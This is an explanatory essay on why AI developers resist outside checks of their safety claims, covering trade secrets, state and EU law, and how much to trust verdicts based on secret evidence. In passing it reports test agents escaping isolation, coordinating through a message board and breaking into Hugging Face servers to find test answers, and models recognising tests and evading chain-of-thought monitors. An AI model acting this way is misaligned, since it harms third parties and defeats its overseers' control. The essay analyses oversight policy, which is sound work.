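# Why AI developers resist outside checks of their safety claims, and how disclosing their secrets affects trust

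## What developers claim, what they keep secret and who can check

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, which the industry calls frontier models. They tell customers, governments and the public that their models are safe enough to train, use and sell. These statements are safety claims, meaning assertions that a model, or the developer's way of handling it, keeps some risk below a stated level. Developers publish many of these claims in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards.

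Much of the evidence stays inside the company. Frontier developers mostly keep private their models' weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves), along with the training data, code, test transcripts and records of what has gone wrong. System cards give results but can include little detail on how the developer reached them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, writing that public information rarely lets an outsider work out under what conditions a test ran, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news.

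How much an outsider with access could check depends on whether the claim is about what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or what the company does.

### Three kinds of claim

Capability claims concern what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) stated that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

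To settle whether Astra meets that definition, someone has to test it against hardened targets with its refusals switched off and enough computing time for a failure to be informative. The evidence is therefore the model's weights (or a private connection to them), the test environments and the transcripts of the attempts. Outsiders can produce some of this evidence if the developer gives them access to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cybersecurity and biology testers model versions with and without safety mitigations. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, has measured how well models such as GPT-5.6 Sol sustain long, multi-step cyber operations.

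It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, because the model may fail a test that was too weak. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the company's second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams made with it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger TheZvi agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. More access to the model would not solve this problem. Even with every published figure, a reader may be unable to check the conclusion without knowing the rule for drawing it from those figures.

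Behaviour claims describe what a model tends to do by default. A typical one, from OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, is that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to provoke bad answers. An outsider could check that comparison fairly well if given the prompts, both models' answers and the grading rules.

People mostly want to know how a model acts when it does not think it is being tested, but models have become better at recognising tests. TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found the newer model better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of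 humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative about behaviour outside the test. But he also saw fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

So the evidence for a behaviour claim has to come partly from places other than tests. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that concentrates on deceptive AI systems, agreed in November 2026 to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims at issue:

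- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Ordinary outside testing mainly helps check the claim about tests. To check the claims about training and internal use, Apollo needs access that no customer has. For the claim about training, it needs training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and records of how staff intervened. For the claim about internal use, it needs the company's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged.

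Developers also make claims about their own practices, saying that they monitor their models, secure them and follow their own rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its cybersecurity benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", where models could use the network only to install software packages through an internal server. Nobody can test that claim by questioning a chatbot. The evidence is in network settings, source code, alert logs and incident records, and some of it is unwritten, such as engineers' knowledge of which alerts their colleagues dismiss without checking.

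Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For instance, a risk may depend on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. An evaluator who receives only the finished model shortly before release cannot see those things. OpenAI seems to accept this, at least in principle. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources OpenAI has offered evaluators include source code, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

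### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's statement about isolation appeared in its announcement that the isolation had failed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. The models ran as agents, with many copies acting step by step and no person directing them. The agents found flaws in the internal package server and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

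The public learned this in stages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models were its own. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described the message board.

OpenAI disclosed the warning signs last, on 26 August. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios found in the accompanying technical report that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff had decided the test did not need to stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a separate analysis with Redwood Research the same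 day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both warnings came before that period.

Not all of this delay was concealment. OpenAI says it made the connection between its agents and the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. The leaders who handled an earlier security problem on 5 July did not know what the other team had seen in May, so for some weeks the company could hardly have disclosed it. Still, outsiders could not have learned of the May and June warnings until OpenAI chose to publish them.

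Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of such failures only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. This is slightly too strong for the attack itself, which the victim disclosed first, but it fits their other case better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Anthropic had not noticed at the time, although the evidence was in its logs. A developer in that position can make a false safety claim in good faith.

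California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then. The article also cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state. The counts alone don't show whether the fifty-odd unreported incidents were serious.

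Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The two accounts may describe different moments. Timestamps on a few alerts and messages would probably settle the question, but those records are private.

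### Who may hold a secret

As the incident shows, a fact can be secret from some people and not from others. A developer that will not publish its evidence can still choose whom to show it to, and each group can do something different with it.

| Who holds the evidence | What they can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few people inside | Act on it, or fail to pass it on | The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May |
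| The whole staff | Compare the company's public statements with what they see at work | Current and former OpenAI employees whose warning about loss of control California quotes |
| The board | Overrule management, though mostly on facts that management supplies | OpenAI's briefings on new controls to its board's Safety and Security Committee |
| A trusted reader, a named person who sees secret evidence so that others can rely on the verdict | Vouch for a claim, or decline to | A proposal by Brundage and colleagues to show some material only to selected members of an audit team, on site |
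| External evaluators, people or organisations outside the developer who test its models or examine its practices | Test, question and report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | METR and Redwood Research in August 2026 |
| Government | Demand documents, sue, make rules | California's subpoenas to OpenAI |
| Rivals | Judge the evidence expertly, and copy it | Other developers, if they saw how a competitor trains its models |
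| The public | Criticise, compare, and in some cases misuse | Readers of a system card |

These groups cannot be ranked simply by how much they know. California had the figure of 80 before the public did, yet it complains that OpenAI refused it details of the incidents and sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A regulator with subpoena powers may in practice see less than an evaluator the company has invited in. Hugging Face, an outsider, knew about the break-in before OpenAI's leaders understood that their own agents were responsible.

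Developers also consider options between full disclosure and secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and that it will instead give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else.

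### Transparency and verification

Transparency means that others can see something, while verification means that they can establish that a claim is true. People often ask for transparency when they want verification, and either can exist without the other.

OpenAI's account of 26 August was unusually transparent, with a dated timeline and verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI selected the passages, and readers cannot confirm that the timeline is complete. They also cannot check the company's statement of 28 July that it had "not identified" other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. The statement may well have been true, but its value depends on how hard the company had looked, and only people with access to the logs could judge that.

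An evaluator can also verify a claim by examining confidential records, then publish a conclusion without releasing them. The public sees almost nothing and has to trust the evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how safe the systems really are. Many relevant details are legitimately confidential, they say, and the disclosed ones often need an expert to interpret them. They propose audits in which independent experts verify a developer's claims using non-public information. They grade these audits by four assurance levels, from lower levels at which the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements to the highest, at which the auditor can rule out material deception by the company.

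They put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest of the four levels, and considered the top two not yet feasible. If that is right, even a good outside review at that time could not have ruled out deliberate deception by the company, so a favourable review supported a weaker conclusion than many readers would have drawn from it. This is not evidence that any company was deceiving its reviewers.

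Evaluators also have little leverage over the access they get. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to Astra before release but got four, NPR reported. A voluntary standard in the field holds that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Several developers have since pledged to give evaluators access on better terms, but no law obliges them to. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators.

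## The reasons for keeping outsiders out

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed independence for evaluators. But the next month Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The two people said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The law strongly supports this concern. Developers have other reasons for caution, some of them harder to admit in public.

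### Trade secrets

Part of a frontier developer's lead is knowledge that would fit on a few pages, such as which mixture of training data worked, or which promising method wasted months of computing time. A rival who learned it would save the time and money needed to discover it.

US federal law can protect such knowledge as a trade secret. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, provided that its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and that it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Until 2016 the test was whether "the public" generally knew the information, rather than people who could profit from it. Under the current test, a technique familiar to every rival laboratory is not a trade secret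 even if the public has never heard of it.

The reasonable-measures condition makes protection depend on how the owner behaves. Suppose a company shows its training recipe to one visitor without restrictions, and later sues a rival for stealing it. The rival can argue that the company never treated the recipe as a secret. The company's lawyers can't know in advance which visitor will matter in a lawsuit, so they have reason to restrict everyone, including a safety evaluator nobody suspects. The statute also permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. If a report the developer approved gives a rival enough of a hint to work out the method, the developer probably has no claim against that rival.

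Still, the law requires reasonable measures, not total isolation. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists confidentiality obligations among the ways a firm can treat information as secret. An evaluator who accepts such an obligation and then publishes the secret without consent commits misappropriation under the statute. Trade secret law therefore gives a developer a strong reason to demand a confidentiality agreement, but a much weaker reason to keep evaluators out.

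Developers can also claim secrecy for many kinds of information. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, lists model architecture, training data, computing resources, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has reached a certain capability could qualify. He compares this to earlier companies' claims of secrecy for cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures and the chemicals used in fracking, the fracturing of rock to release oil and gas. The fracking comparison is the most useful, because competitors could copy the recipe from the list of chemicals, and neighbours need the same list to judge the danger.

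AI developers face the same overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that information the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Hattingh gives a hypothetical case in which a developer invents a very efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce from its basic premise alone. If the developer published enough for readers to judge the test, competitors could copy it. The developer's objection to publishing would be honest, but the public would still be unable to tell whether the test was any good.

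Some claims of secrecy are weaker. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only after someone sues. Until then, as Hattingh points out, a firm does best to treat anything that is arguably a trade secret as one.

### Evaluators who move to rivals

The companies also worry, according to Reuters' sources, that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a time, could take proprietary information to competitors. An evaluator may work at one laboratory this month and at its competitor the next, or take a job there. They would still remember what they saw, even after returning the company's laptop.

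US trade secret law covers some of what employees remember. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, says that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but it treats the employee's personal skills separately. In AI research, the two are hard to separate. Someone who has watched a monitoring method fail at one company will avoid it at the next, perhaps without mentioning the first company or even thinking about it. A court would struggle to call that theft, even though the second company benefits by not having to run the experiment itself.

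Reuters reports this as a fear and gives no example of an evaluator who did it. Developers already have similar losses through their own staff. In the essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff remarks that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Evaluators would add to these losses, but there are far fewer evaluators than employees. Still, an evaluator who visits several competitors in a year could carry more information between them than a typical employee does, so developers can reasonably want contract terms that limit this.

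### Stolen models and dangerous findings

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and the developer can't switch that copy off. Each additional person or machine with access gives a thief another way to get the weights. California's law on frontier developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same requirement. A developer that casually gave outsiders its weights would be neglecting a risk that both states expect it to manage.

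An evaluator's findings can also be dangerous. A reliable way around a model's refusals is in effect a set of instructions for misusing it. The strongest support for secrecy here comes from people who otherwise want more openness. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues for publishing more safety work, but makes an exception for successful attacks on the safeguards of capable models already available to the public.

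This is a good reason to guard weights and attack methods. It is a much weaker reason to withhold incident records or the rules for handling alerts from an evaluator, since nobody can run a model from those, though a careless release could help an attacker find gaps. Keeping outsiders out also doesn't protect against every breach. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer's own agents broke out of the test environment.

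### Lawsuits, regulators and investors

Developers may also resist outside checks because a bad result could hurt the company. They have little reason to say so, so the evidence for this motive is mostly indirect.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) attributes the lack of outside testing to companies' "fear of exposing flaws in their products". It reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected people who tested models in good faith. The companies' terms did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get past their refusals), even to assess threats to national security. The policies are well documented, but the motive is inferred from them. A company could also have written those terms with criminals in mind and never added an exception for researchers.

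When METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face incident, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings, but experienced evaluators evidently believe that a harsh report could make developers less likely to invite evaluators in future.

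A rule against false safety claims may give companies a small incentive not to commission the checks that would expose such claims. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with an evaluator's warning in its files will find that exemption harder to claim than one that never commissioned an evaluation. Other developers can also see from California's suit against OpenAI, which cites the company's own alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control, that an internal count can end up in a complaint.

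Fines probably explain little of the reluctance. The bill that Illinois legislators sent to the governor set penalties of up to $3 million per violation and did not let private citizens sue, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Reuters describes the companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. For a company worth $1 trillion, $3 million is three millionths of its value. A report that made investors doubt whether the company could safely sell its next model might plausibly cost it far more, but Reuters does not describe any investor reacting to an evaluation.

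Developers may also fear that an auditor will wrongly judge their model unsafe. While the Illinois bill was in committee, the state's Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to prevent his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators amended the bill to clarify who could do the work. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a representative of the trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations". This worry is fair because an incompetent auditor who wrongly declares a model dangerous can harm the company as much as a competent one who is right. But it is a reason to choose qualified auditors and let the company respond to their findings, rather than to do without auditors.

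### Staff time and spoiled tests

Outside evaluations take work from the developer's staff, who have to keep an unreleased model running for the evaluators, grant them the right permissions, collect logs and explain them. The engineers who can do this are often also preparing the release. Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

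Outside investigations can take longer than planned. METR and Redwood planned two days on site for their investigation at OpenAI, and Reuters reports that they spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Better preparation by OpenAI might have saved both sides time.

Delay matters more than staff hours if a competitor is about to release a similar model. A company that waits several weeks for an evaluator's verdict can lose customers to one that does not wait, so even a developer that wants the check may hesitate to be the only one to accept it. A legal duty on all large developers removes most of this difficulty with voluntary evaluation, and companies with billions in revenue can afford the staff hours to host a few evaluators.

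Another practical worry is that if an evaluator publishes its test questions and answers, they can end up in the text on which developers train the next model. A high score may then reflect memorization. This is a sound reason to keep the questions private, but not to withhold the score or a description of what the test measured.

Evaluators need protection against contamination from developers at least as much as developers need it from the public. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a rule that forbids signatory developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' test runs without express permission. It also cites Anthropic's statement that evaluators use a connection that retains no data. The risk of contamination is therefore a reason to keep developers out of evaluators' files, but it hardly justifies refusing evaluators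 access to what developers hold.

A more speculative version of the worry is that publishing safety research could slightly worsen the problem it studies. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, coined the phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on text about AI systems behaving badly becomes more likely to behave that way. He suggests filtering such text out of the training data, which would still let researchers publish.

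### Safety research as a competitive advantage

Some developers may also want to keep their safety methods to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding", meaning that a developer leaves important safety research unpublished, at least for a while, for commercial reasons.

A company could benefit from keeping its safety methods secret in several ways. Business customers value reliability, and a company loses a selling point if rivals learn how to match it. A method that stops models from gaming how their tasks are scored also makes them more useful. If governments tighten the rules, a developer that already has the necessary techniques can comply first and win customers from those that don't. And a company may hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it on its own models.

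The evidence from inside the companies is mixed, and the essay acknowledges that parts of its argument are speculative. It quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its work relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mostly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao warned that his own freedom might not be typical.

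Google DeepMind appears to have had a more formal policy. The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. By contrast, a senior researcher at Anthropic said that staff there were generally very free to publish, and that the effort of writing up work was weighed against the usefulness of the result.

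That effort may explain more of the unpublished safety work than strategy does. The essay suggests that most of it probably goes unpublished for lack of time or because the results are too small for a paper. The essay's clearest statement of the commercial motive comes from the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as private knowledge that gave their companies an edge. One called the data "the new gold", because whoever developed the solutions first would reach the market first. AI companies may think the same way, but their employees' published remarks don't establish this.

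When a company doesn't publish its safety work, whatever its motive, another company may release a model that the work would have made safer. Outside researchers may also spend months on a problem that the first company has already solved.

### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any.

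Developers may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted text for five years. Under the clause, the developer decides what is necessary, and the state has no set procedure for inspecting or challenging a redaction. The public can't obtain incident reports or assessments of internal use through a records request, because the law exempts both from California's public records act.

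While such bills were still in draft, Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk, and letting the state contest redactions. He noted that several states' fracking rules already make companies defend their secrecy claims against a possible challenge, and that federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition for such a challenge. The redaction clauses that California and Illinois enacted include neither proposal.

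He also warned that a generous clause could be hard to tighten later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution limits the government's power to take property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a protected expectation of secrecy for data it submitted under a government promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted without one. In 2002 a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though the government had made no explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let the companies keep them secret. If AI developers spend years redacting whatever they consider necessary, a court might find that they too had come to rely on secrecy.

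Illinois went further than California on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

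The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to keep the material confidential and read it on the premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Legislators added protocols for protecting proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns about the bill.

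The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but does not directly check whether its models are safe. That check includes the redaction rules, so an auditor could conclude that a redaction was unnecessary. Hattingh, discussing a similar duty in the earlier bills, doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims of secrecy.

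State officials will probably see less than the auditor. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, then sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain the unredacted version sometimes, since the law exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests.

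The European Union protects secrets mainly by placing a duty on those who receive them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the AI Act's introductory text, everyone involved in applying the law should respect trade secrets and other confidential information. A critic writing in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the Act's confidentiality rules favor companies in practice, because a company can obstruct a regulator merely by asserting confidentiality.

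The written rules now give companies little room to refuse outside checks of general-purpose models, including frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that fails to provide access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may extend to source code, weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission can dismiss those who fail to protect them. These rules came a year after the criticism and answer it on paper, though a company could still argue over the scope of each request.

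### Telling a sound reason from a pretext

Illinois and the EU both accept that developers have secrets worth protecting, but they restrict outside reviewers instead of excluding them. This suggests a way to test a developer's objection to review, which is to ask whether it would disappear if the reviewer had to keep the material secret, work only on the company's devices, or report only a verdict. If it would, and the developer still refuses on those terms, the developer probably has another reason.

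| Objection | Would those conditions remove it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Usually, because the reviewer carries nothing away and publishes no methods | Cases in which the verdict itself reveals a secret |
| Knowledge carried to rivals | Partly, because a secrecy duty lets the developer sue but does not erase memory | Some risk, depending on what the reviewer saw and where they work next |
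| Theft of weights | Largely, if the reviewer uses only the company's devices | The small risk that comes with any additional user |
| Misuse of findings | Yes, if the reviewer reports that an attack worked without explaining how | Little |
| Lawsuits, regulators and investors | No, because a bad verdict does the damage | Fear of a true finding, or of a mistaken one |
| Staff time and delay | No, and supervising visitors adds to the work | A cost to weigh against the benefit |
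| Contaminated tests | Yes, if the test questions stay secret | Little |
| Safety methods as an advantage | Yes, because a reviewer can judge a method without passing it on | A reason not to publish, but not a reason to refuse a reviewer |

A developer's objection to outside checks is not necessarily a pretext if it still applies after conditions are set to protect the developer's secrets. Checks take staff time however well the secrets are protected, so a developer that gives this as a reason may be telling the truth. One can then ask whether more money or an earlier start would solve the problem.

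A developer that fears a bad verdict may be afraid that the verdict will be unfair. One way to test this is to ask whether it would accept a qualified reviewer if the developer could check the draft for errors and publish a reply. A company that still refuses is most likely worried that the reviewer will find real problems.

Under the test, trade secrets can hardly justify the ban in the terms of service that Stanford HAI criticised, because researchers who test a public product from an ordinary account see no weights, source code or internal documents. Preventing misuse is a better reason, because a company can't easily tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's. But the company could register researchers and require them to report dangerous findings privately. If it will do neither, concern about misuse no longer explains the ban.

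To protect a trade secret in an evaluator's report, a developer needs to be able to remove the passages that contain it, but does not need to approve the evaluator's conclusions or tone. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, which fits its stated reason of confidentiality. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models operate. Requiring approval could prevent honest mistakes, but a right to comment would prevent most of them without letting the company block a report.

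Outside review is hardest when the reviewer's conclusion would reveal the developer's secret. Suppose a developer has found a cheaper way to train models that also makes their reasoning unreadable to its monitors. An evaluator who reported that the monitors no longer work, and why, would tell competitors roughly what the developer discovered. Reporting only that the safeguards are inadequate would protect the secret, but readers couldn't tell how serious the problem is or whether other companies' models share it. Binding the evaluator to secrecy or confining the work to company machines doesn't help, because the developer would be harmed by publication of the finding the public most needs.

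## When a claim is believable although its evidence is secret

When a reviewer publishes a verdict but not the evidence behind it, readers can start to judge how much to believe it by asking how likely they would have been to hear the same verdict if it were false.

### How far a statement should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can be used to calculate how much a reader should believe a claim whose evidence is secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's safety claim is true. The company would always make the claim if it were true, and would still make it 90% of the time if it were false, perhaps because it had missed the problem or wanted to sell the model. In 100 such cases, the reader would hear a true claim 60 times and a false one 36 times (90% of the remaining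 40). After hearing the claim, the reader should therefore think the chance that it is true is 60/96, or about 63%.

The company's claim raises the reader's confidence by less than three percentage points, even if the reader doesn't think the company is dishonest. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it leaves the reader's belief unchanged, whatever that belief was, and shows that this happens exactly when the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is. A claim is close to neutral if the company would make it 90% of the time when it was false.

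Suppose instead that an independent reviewer passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If the reader again starts out 60% confident, then out of 100 such claims the reviewer would pass 57 true ones and 12 false ones. A pass would therefore raise the reader's confidence to 57/69, or about 83%.

If the company can make half of the reviewer's bad findings look clean, a clean report is much weaker evidence. The reviewer fails 70% of false claims, but the public sees half of those failures as passes, so a false claim gets a clean report 65% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a true claim. A clean report therefore raises belief in the claim only to about 69%.

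| What the reader sees | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Belief afterwards, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own claim | 100% | 90% | 63% |
| A clean report from an independent reviewer | 95% | 30% | 83% |
| A clean report when the company can make half of the bad findings look clean | 97.5% | 65% | 69% |
| A clean report from an independent reviewer who passes fewer false claims | 95% | 10% | 93% |
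| A bad report from an independent reviewer | 5% | 70% | 10% |

Readers have to apply this discount even to a company that changed nothing, because they can't tell its report from an altered one. A company with a true claim therefore has a selfish reason to give up control over the report. A bad report lowers belief to about 10% whether or not the company can disguise others, but readers see only half as many bad reports when it can.

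The table also shows why access matters. A reviewer who passed every true claim but still passed 30% of false ones would hardly improve on the original 83%. Cutting the share of false claims that pass from 30% to 10% raises belief to 93%. Training records and alert logs are valuable mainly because they help a reviewer catch false claims that would survive a test of the finished model. Readers rarely know how many false claims a reviewer lets through, but this could be estimated by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds.

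A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If their errors are unrelated and each has the original error rates, two clean reports would raise belief to about 94%. But if both reviewers worked from the same incomplete logs, the second report would add little.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Most safety assurances are close to cheap talk. Brundage and colleagues point out that less careful developers can therefore make similar claims to careful ones while spending less on safety. In a post about a report it helped write, OpenAI similarly warned that claims outsiders cannot verify could encourage competitors to cut corners.

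A costly signal is an action that costs a speaker more if their claim is false than if it is true. Possible signals for companies include prices, advertising, published test results, warranties and returns policies, all of which *Communicating Quality* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2007) lists as ways firms tell buyers about quality.

Warranties are useful when buyers can't judge quality directly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a car, whose construction is hard to describe or verify although anyone can see whether it breaks down. A guarantee against breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more, so buyers suspect a maker who refuses to give one. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for harm that its model causes. This would work tolerably for small, frequent failures but badly for catastrophes,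 because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and a careless developer would then be promising money it could never pay. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm, as Hugging Face was at first.

A developer's reputation can also give people some reason to believe a claim when the evidence is secret. Klein and Leffler note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as reasons for firms to keep their word when no third party enforces it. But a company loses its reputation for honesty only if people discover the false claim, which is likely to take longer the more evidence the developer keeps private.

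Inviting an independent reviewer can itself be a costly signal, giving readers some evidence that a company's claim is true before the reviewer reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clean report is worth $20 million to a company and a bad one costs it $100 million. With the reviewer from the first example, a company that knows its claim is true gains $14 million on average (95% of 20, minus 5% of 100). A company that knows its claim is false loses $64 million on average, so it won't invite the reviewer.

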